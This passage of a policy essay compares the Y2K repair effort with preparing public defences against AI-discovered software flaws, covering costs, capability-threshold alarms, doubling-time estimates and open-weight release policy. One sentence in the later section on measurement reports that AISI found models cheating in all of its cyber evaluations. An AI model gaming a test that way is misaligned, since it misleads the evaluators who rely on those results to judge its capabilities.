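A quicker repair, called windowing, kept the two digits but changed how the program read them. For example, a program might read 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029 and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999. This works until the end of 2029, after which the program will read 2030 as 1930. Two repaired systems could also read the same two digits as different years if they used different cutoff years, which is one reason to test them together.

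A cruder method was to set the clock back to 1972. Like 2000, 1972 was a leap year, and its dates fell on the same weekdays, so a machine that needed only the correct day of the week could keep running.

There wasn't time to fix everything, so agencies had to set priorities. In April 1998 GAO recommended that the government rank its most important services and fix the systems behind them first. In March 1999 the budget office named 42 such programmes, a number that later rose to 43. They included Medicare (health insurance for older Americans), food stamps and federal electricity. The target date for finishing repairs had arrived by the time the list came out, so it was more useful for guiding the final tests than the repairs.

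The government also needed people who understood old software, so it let agencies rehire retired staff without the usual cut to their salary or military pension. To keep staff who might otherwise leave, agencies could pay bonuses of up to 10% of salary, or up to 25% with special approval. John Koskinen, who chaired the President's council, recalled in Government Executive's *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic* (2020) that he might have been the only person willing to take the job. He set up more than 25 working groups with industry.

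### What it cost

| Spending | Estimate | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | $8.34 billion | White House budget office |
| United States, public and private | About $100 billion | Commerce Department |
| United States, public and private | $134 billion | International Data Corporation |
| United States, public and private | $150 to $225 billion | Gartner |
| World | $320 billion | International Data Corporation |
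| World | $500 billion | A *Newsweek* journalist |

These figures appear in the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). The federal figure is the most reliable, because agencies had to report their costs every quarter. GAO's 1999 testimony *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* gives the first federal estimate, made in February 1997, as $2.3 billion. The figure more than tripled as agencies learned how much work they had.

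Estimates for the private sector vary more because organisations had no common way of counting costs. Many assumed a dollar for each line of code. The totals also include new computers that companies would have bought a few years later anyway, so the extra cost of Y2K was lower than the total spending.

In October 1998 Congress voted $3.35 billion in emergency money, including $1.1 billion for the Defense Department. The total was equal to about 40% of the final federal cost. Agencies could draw on the money with White House approval, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Year 2000 Computer Problem*. The money came 20 months after GAO's high-risk listing, slightly longer than the ordinary budget cycle takes.

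### The law that let companies talk

Companies could have saved time by telling each other which products failed and which repairs worked. Many kept quiet because they feared lawsuits over anything they said about a product and worried that cooperating with competitors might break antitrust law.

The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act of 19 October 1998 reduced both risks by limiting companies' liability for statements made in good faith. Afterwards, several large telephone companies offered to share what they knew with smaller ones, and electricity industry leaders held regional conferences on faulty chips and how to test for them. A second law, in July 1999, discouraged lawsuits over Y2K failures themselves.

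President Clinton's council and the industry credited the 1998 law with opening up discussion, but nobody measured how many repairs it sped up. The law came only 14 months before the deadline.

### What failed in January 2000

The most serious known American failure was at a ground station for intelligence satellites. The Defense Department couldn't process data from one satellite system at first and didn't restore full service until 3 January, but backup procedures covered its most urgent needs. A system that warns of dangerous wind changes near airports failed at eight sites for about two hours, which could have mattered in bad weather.

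Other failures were a nuisance. Some credit card companies billed customers twice, and Oregon paid some benefits a day late. On 29 February, Louisiana's system for checking who qualified for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, went down for about ten hours because it didn't recognise the date.

Many more incidents probably went unreported, since companies gained nothing by reporting them. Thirty-two countries told the international Y2K centre that they had no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries.

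### Did the repair prevent a disaster?

Sceptics argue that experts exaggerated the danger, because countries that did much less also got through January without serious trouble. Italy, Spain and Russia, for example, spent less per person than the United States.

The Senate committee gave several replies. These countries depended less on computers, and their systems were less connected. They did more repairs in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders realised, with tools and advice from countries that had started earlier. Multinational companies had pushed for preparations in the places where they operated. Many organisations also set their clocks back, or put extra staff on duty and switched to manual work.

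These replies are plausible, but they partly support the sceptics. If some organisations could manage with late repairs and extra staff, others may have spent more than they needed to. Still, the comparison is mainly evidence about the last part of American spending. It can't show what would have happened without repairs, because the low-spending countries made them too.

Medicare claims are more direct evidence that the fault was real. By mid-February 2000, 872 healthcare providers and other senders had submitted at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099, and officials traced most of them to providers that hadn't upgraded their systems. Similar errors across banks, insurers and pension offices would have caused a great deal of harm, even if each error was easy to correct.

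The fears about chips inside machinery were much less accurate. The forecast failure rate was 2% to 3% in late 1998 and early 1999, but tests in the last months of 1999 suggested it was 0.001%. For a million chips, that means ten failures instead of at least 20,000. Many of the most frightening predictions, such as long power cuts, were based on widespread failures of these chips.

So without the repair there would probably have been widespread errors in payments and records, but not the collapse that some people had predicted. The Senate's Year 2000 committee judged the spending necessary, though it was hardly neutral, having urged people to prepare. The best argument for the spending is how little people knew at the time. In February 1999 the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem (1999) admitted that it couldn't predict what would happen because "the data simply does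 not exist". Earlier tests of chips might have saved a lot of money.

### How an AI test finding differs

Some commentators compared AI-found software flaws to Y2K as soon as Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. Mogull (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here*, called this a Y2K-level moment. He thinks the Y2K repair succeeded because it had a hard deadline and national resources, and he wants governments to treat AI-found flaws the same way. Dash (2026), in *Y2K 2.0*, also believes the repair worked, but points out that this time nobody knows which systems have the fault or when the deadline is.

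| Feature | Y2K | A finding that AI can exploit software flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Date | The same for almost everyone | Unknown, and different for each flaw |
| Fault | Known, though hard to locate | Unknown until somebody finds it |
| Adversary | None | Attackers who can learn from each fix |
| Repair | Could be permanent, though many were temporary | Removes one flaw while others remain |
| Cost | Fell mostly on the system's owner | Falls partly on suppliers and volunteers |

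An uncertain date is worse than a certain one even when the average warning is the same. Suppose a defence takes 12 months to build. If attacks are certain to begin in month 14, the defence is ready two months early. If they are equally likely to begin at any time between months 4 and 24, the average is still 14 months, but there is a 40% chance that they begin before the defence is ready, since (12 − 4) / (24 − 4) = 0.4.

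People take official targets less seriously than the Y2K date itself, because computers don't stop working when an agency misses a target. Little more than half of the federal agencies met the March 1999 target for Y2K repairs, although nearly all their critical systems were ready by the end of December. CISA has also missed several targets for its incident-reporting rule.

Y2K was also easier to discuss publicly because there was no adversary. The US Food and Drug Administration ran a public website listing which medical devices had the fault, and it received about 317,000 inquiries in 18 months. A similar list of devices with unpatched security flaws would help attackers choose their targets. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* warned in October 1999 that protecting against continuous hostile attack would raise a much broader range of issues than Y2K had.

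Y2K also came to an end. Although most repairs outside the United States only set clocks back temporarily, according to the Senate committee, programmers could move on once they had properly fixed the dates in a program. By contrast, in October 2026, after the PHP flaws became public, the head of the internet company Cloudflare predicted about two years of weekly alarms, according to The Indian Express' *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say*. A government can cancel other projects and recall retired programmers for one emergency, but it can't do so indefinitely.

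Finally, owners had a stronger reason to pay for Y2K repairs. If R is the cost of a repair, H the harm from a failure and p the chance that the failure happens, the repair is worth paying for when

p · H > R

For a billing program with two-digit years, the probability of harm without a repair, p, was close to 1. Attackers have historically exploited about 5% or 6% of software flaws, says Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, according to Mint's *PHP cyber glitch*. At 5%, an owner with no other information would pay for a repair only if the harm from an attack would be at least 20 times the repair's cost. The owner may also have to wait for a supplier or an unpaid open-source maintainer to write the fix.

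### Which lessons still apply

The White House budget office told GAO in 2000 that Y2K had been much simpler than computer security, because it was a finite problem with a fixed deadline, and that the same approach might not work again. GAO agreed that Y2K was unique but thought many of the methods could be reused.

Inventory is the easiest part of the Y2K repair to reuse, because an organisation has to know what software it runs whatever flaw appears next. Mogull puts it first among his priorities, ahead of faster patching. The Y2K inventories were mostly one-off efforts, but a list of software goes out of date whenever someone installs a new program, so defenders now need one that updates automatically.

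Triage also still works, but ranking systems by importance, as Y2K managers could, is no longer enough. A security team also has to consider whether an attacker can reach each system. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre therefore advises organisations to start with internet-facing equipment and work inwards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*.

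Public progress reports put pressure on managers who were behind. A House subcommittee graded federal agencies, and the Energy Department said the grades got senior managers' attention. In 1997 the White House budget office sorted the 24 agencies into three groups by progress, and only eight were making enough. It later made the slower ones report every month. Governments could publish similar figures for patching, such as the share of critical flaws that each agency fixes on time, as long as they don't identify the systems that are still vulnerable. Voluntary figures may leave gaps. For example, GAO found that the President's council at first lacked data on railways, healthcare and local police.

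Legal protection for companies that share information is at least as useful now as it was for Y2K, because one company's discovery can protect many others. In 2000, Congress began considering a cybersecurity law modelled on the Y2K one. Unlike the Y2K problem, software flaws have no end date, so a temporary law such as the one Gold Eagle relies on needs repeated renewal.

Keeping extra staff on duty to handle failures is much harder to copy. On the night of 31 December 1999, technicians around the world were at work, ready to fix whatever broke. Few organisations could keep that many people on duty every night for years.

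## Starting defences before the test finding arrives

Dangerous AI capabilities have no fixed arrival date like Y2K's, so a government needs another signal to start work. Because models' test results have risen fairly steadily, it can choose a capability level below the dangerous one and start building the defence when a model reaches it.

### How low to set the alarm

Suppose capability doubles every d months, and a defence begun only when testers find the dangerous capability would be ready s months too late. The shortfall s is the time margin with its sign reversed, so a margin of −4 months means s = 4. Work has to begin s months earlier, when capability still has s/d doublings to go. As a share of the dangerous level, the alarm belongs at

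a = 2^(−s/d)

If capability doubles every four months, a four-month shortfall equals one doubling, so the alarm must sound at half the dangerous level. A 28-month shortfall, near the worst estimate for the backlog of unpatched software flaws, equals seven doublings, so the alarm must sound at 1/128 of that level.

Testers can apply these fractions to a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, that the model completes with a given reliability. In a hypothetical case where the dangerous level is an 80% success rate on cyber tasks that take an expert 40 hours, the first alarm would be at 20 hours and the second at just under 19 minutes.

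Models have already passed 19 minutes. AISI put the 80% horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, at 16 minutes, and that model was not the best at cyber when it came out. By mid-2026 the best models had reached roughly two hours under the same test conditions, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which is still more than four doublings below the 40-hour level. The alarm for the slow defence had therefore probably sounded by late 2025.

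That alarm would have been hard to act on. A model that can do 19 minutes of an expert's work isn't frightening, so anyone who began a costly programme at that point would have been relying on a forecast of seven more doublings. For slow defences, it is simpler to plan directly from the forecast. Planners can estimate when the capability might arrive, subtract the defence's lead time, and start at once if the resulting date has passed.

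### How quickly capability has been doubling

Estimates of d for cyber skills have changed quickly. In December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that the length of some cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. By February 2026, AISI had cut its estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend.

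Other estimates since 2024 are similar. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from software tests by METR, a research non-profit. Working with ten professional security experts, Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 5.7 months for offensive cyber skills, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Planning around four months, the fast end of these estimates, seems right because the newest models were above trend.

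| Doubling time | Alarm for a 4-month shortfall | Alarm for a 12-month shortfall | Alarm for a 28-month shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 71% | 35% | 1/11 |
| 4.7 months | 55% | 17% | 1/62 |
| 4 months | 50% | 1/8 | 1/128 |
| 2.5 months | 33% | 1/28 | About 1/2,350 |

A planner who used the December figure for a defence with a 12-month shortfall would have set the alarm at 35% of the dangerous level. If capability actually doubles every 4.7 months, that alarm gives only seven months' warning (1.5 doublings × 4.7 months), so the defence is five months late.

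Models' current capabilities are also hard to measure. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The ends of that interval are about three and a half doublings apart, or 14 months of progress if d is 4 months. In METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), a researcher who helped develop the method puts more trust in the long-run trend than in the figure for any single model.

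The trend has weaknesses too. Most of METR's longer tasks have no measured human completion time, so researchers estimate one. In 2026 METR fixed a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' horizon estimates by up to 20% (METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026)). A 20% drop equals just over a month of progress at a four-month doubling time. AISI's cyber trend relies on only six tasks of eight hours or more, although the February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out.

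Both sets of tests are running out of hard tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and AISI's longest task takes 12 hours. Neither set could confirm that a model had reached the 20-hour alarm in the example. METR also has limited staff and skips some models. In May 2026 it had not published a horizon for GPT-5.5, one of the two models that had broken AISI's trend.

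None of these figures gives a doubling time for biology. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer-use tasks than for software tasks, so a level set for one skill can't simply be applied to another.

### Sudden jumps and missed capabilities

The formula works only if capability rises smoothly. A jump by a factor of J uses up d · log₂(J) months of warning at once, so a fourfold jump uses up eight months when d is 4. Suppose the best model is at 40% of the dangerous level and the alarm is set at 50%. If the next model is four times as capable, it reaches 160% and passes the alarm and the dangerous level together.

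A new model may improve sharply at some skills and not others. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 59% on simulated multi-stage attacks, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models were almost equal at evading detection, with 52% for Astra and 51% for Sol. A defence that depends on detecting intruders may therefore need a separate warning based on evasion tests.

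A test that misses part of a capability delays the warning in the same way. The usual cause is a limit on the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that the model may read and write. AISI found that tasks that take humans longer also require more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. Raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million lengthened the best models' time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14.

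That sevenfold difference equals about 11 months of progress at a four-month doubling time. In the invented example, the best models would be 17 months from the 40-hour level by the first measurement and 6 months from it by the second. Attackers could afford the larger allowance, because in AISI's tests a run with twice as many tokens cost about $85 on a leading closed model.

The limit also affects the measured speed of progress, because newer models make better use of extra computing. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper with the higher limit. If d were 4 months with the lower limit, it would be 2.5 months with the higher one, as in the last row of the table.

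Planners who know that a test underestimates capability can lower the alarm threshold to compensate. For the 4-month shortfall, dividing one half by seven puts the threshold at 1/14 of the dangerous level, or just under three hours in the example. The best models, measured at two hours in mid-2026, would have reached that threshold about two months later. Even a fairly fast defence may therefore need its alarm set close to the present level of capability.

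Tests can also overstate a model's skill if the model cheats, and AISI has found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. METR looks for cheating and has people review suspicious runs before it publishes, which makes false alarms less likely but delays the results.

Setting the alarm to trigger at a lower level of capability can't protect against every surprise. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a breakthrough in training could let a model skip the expected sequence of skills. They think evaluations can show the latest point at which people must act, but warn against waiting until then.

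### Deciding to start on uncertain evidence

Forecasts can be wrong by many years. METR cites the AI Futures timelines model, in which changing one uncertain setting moves the predicted arrival of the first automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. A government therefore has to use probabilities to decide when to start defence programmes, and accept that some will prove unnecessary.

Let p be the probability that the threat arrives, A the harm that an early start would prevent if it does, and C the cost. Starting now is better than never starting when

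p · A > C

A government can also wait for a test finding and pay only if the threat turns out to be real. Let A′ be the smaller amount of harm that the late defence would then prevent. Starting now is better than waiting when

p · (A − A′) > (1 − p) · C

The left side is the average extra harm that an early start prevents, and the right side is the average amount spent on false alarms. The formula assumes that the finding reliably shows whether the threat is real. If tests sometimes miss a capability, waiting is worse than the formula implies.

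Suppose a programme to protect hospital networks costs $200 million (all figures here are invented). If AI-assisted attacks come, starting early prevents $2 billion of harm and starting late prevents $800 million. If the chance of attacks is 20%, starting early prevents an expected $240 million more harm than starting late (0.2 × $1.2 billion). The expected waste is $160 million (0.8 × $200 million), so the government should start now.

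Starting early and waiting for the finding cost the same on average when the probability of the threat is one in seven, or about 14%, even though six of every seven such programmes would prepare for a threat that never came. Between 10% and 14%, starting early is better than doing nothing, but waiting for the finding is better still.

The break-even probability is lower if the defence is useful even without the AI threat. If the hospital programme also prevented $120 million of harm from ordinary criminals, its net cost would fall to $80 million and the break-even probability to about 6%. If the ordinary benefits exceeded $200 million, the government could justify the programme whatever its view about AI.

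Offline backups, lists of installed software, cleaner indoor air and spare transformers all have benefits of this kind. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan make the same point about screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials, which would help against biological attacks planned without AI. These defences include some of the slowest to build, so it makes sense to start them first.

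The value of other measures depends much more on the AI threat. Examples are updating DNA-screening software to catch sequences that AI tools have altered, and keeping a team ready to test new open-weight models. A government that doubts the threat can begin with the cheap early steps, such as designs and draft contracts. If spending $10 million on these preserved half of the $1.2 billion advantage in the example, it would be worthwhile at any probability of the threat above about 1.6%.

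### Ways to get more warning

Developers can lengthen the warning by restricting access to a model, but only until a competitor sells something similar. A competitor did so 16 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview.

Delaying open-weight releases postpones the more important date, when people can use the capability without safeguards. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose that developers release the weights of advanced models only when they have credible evidence that the risks can be managed, while governments invest in public preparation. They don't want to end open release. They found no common standard for deciding when a release was safe, so one company could release the weights of a model that another considered too dangerous to release.

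A three-month delay by every leading open-weight developer would help defences with small shortfalls far more than those with large ones. With d at 4, the delay would cut a 4-month shortfall to one month, and the alarm could sound at 84% of the dangerous level instead of 50%. It would cut a 28-month shortfall to 25 months, and the alarm would still have to sound at 1/76 of the dangerous level. If one capable developer refused to join, neither defence would gain much.

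Governments could also learn of a finding when the testers do instead of when the public does. Leicht and Phillips-Robins recommend starting with voluntary reviews by CAISI and eventually having Congress set reporting rules. They suggest that a few weeks' lead may have been enough for the companies that control important software to deal with Mythos. That could be true for a browser maker with its own engineers, but fixes to shared software typically take three to five months even when everyone prioritizes them.

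Better forecasts could add much more time, because people can act on them before the capability exists. The US order on DNA screening in October 2023 came almost 21 months before OpenAI's finding about ChatGPT agent. Toner supports trials that measure how much models help novices with biological tasks, partly because the trials make such forecasts clearer. AISI is trying to use shorter runs, which need less computing, to predict how a model would perform with a large computing allowance. It is also trying to find out how large the allowance must be before extra computing stops revealing harder tasks that the model can do.

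### Preventing the spread or preparing for it

Some people think governments should stop dangerous capabilities from spreading at all. In a 2025 paper, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang compared this to preventing the spread of weapons. Toner describes their plan as tracking advanced chips, securing model weights against theft, and building safeguards into the models.

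Toner accepts much of the reasoning behind the plan, including that enough people would attempt an attack, that society can't currently be sure of stopping them, and that one success could kill millions. She objects because the cost of matching a given capability keeps falling. She asks readers to imagine nuclear technology in which a bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would start by watching large stocks of uranium and end up watching anyone with a big enough plot of land, since soil naturally contains a little. In AI, she says, a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. She would therefore accept a short delay and use the time to build defences.

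Defenders of the stricter plan can answer that a short delay is nearly useless against a pathogen. Vaccines and stockpiles may take years to prepare, so if nobody has started, society has to keep the capability from spreading for years. Toner replies that preparation should begin once there is a clear forecast, long before the capability spreads. She also finds that many people who call for non-proliferation, when pressed, want only a delay of a year or two, which is close to her own position.

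Kapoor and Narayanan are more worried about what governments would do to enforce restrictions. They expect that governments would need ever stronger powers to keep a lead of a few months. Governments might first license model releases, then limit open weights, and then limit what researchers may publish. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of restrictions to say in advance where they would stop. They cite American controls on encryption software as a precedent. Those controls, which the government eventually relaxed, could have held back a technology that online banking now depends on.

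However, even a short delay can be valuable. If a software flaw takes four months to fix, a three-month delay provides most of the time needed. Kapoor and Narayanan's alternative also relies on governments that they admit have been poor at funding and coordinating defences. They answer that neglecting those defences makes restriction more dangerous, because one breakthrough in cheaper training could spread the capability to everyone at once, and would then do more damage.

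In cyber, the evidence supports a short delay in releasing open-weight models, combined with preparation. These models have trailed closed ones by months, so a policy that depends on holding them back for years looks unrealistic, but some important repairs also take only months.

The case for restriction is stronger in biology, because developers may be able to withhold the dangerous knowledge without withholding the model. In October 2026 AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had left hazardous material out of the training data. The method was effective and did little harm to the models' other abilities, but further training could undo it. Because the length of the delay it provides is uncertain, it does not justify postponing stockpiles that take years to build.

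### Whether safety frameworks name any public defences

A developer or government could write this kind of preparation into its plans by linking a capability threshold to a particular public defence and its lead time. The best-known commitments, such as those OpenAI attaches to its High and Critical levels, concern the developer's own conduct. According to Özcan and colleagues, so does the European Union's voluntary code of July 2025, which for open-weight developers emphasises safeguards before release, documentation and telling users about the risks.

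None of these provisions would trigger an order for respirators or a programme to secure water systems. It is unclear whether any developer's full framework or any government plan in force in 2026 contains a provision that would, since summaries can leave out detailed commitments. The nearest American example is the June 2026 order that led to Gold Eagle. It named a defence and a deadline, but officials wrote it after the Mythos announcement, not as an automatic response to a threshold.

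A workable provision would name the defence, the test result that starts work on it, the people responsible, the money available and the expected lead time. For example, a government could decide that when a model reliably completes three-hour cyber tasks, the energy department must start paying utilities to monitor their control networks. The department would have to report each year how many utilities were covered.

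Somebody would also have to measure how prepared the country already was, because a half-finished defence needs less warning than one nobody has started. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, suggest tracking measures such as how quickly organisations install patches and the size of medical stockpiles. When they tried this for Australia, they found weaknesses, including in stockpiling and the screening of purchases. But they had no agreed standard for how much preparation would be enough, and some of the data were out of date.
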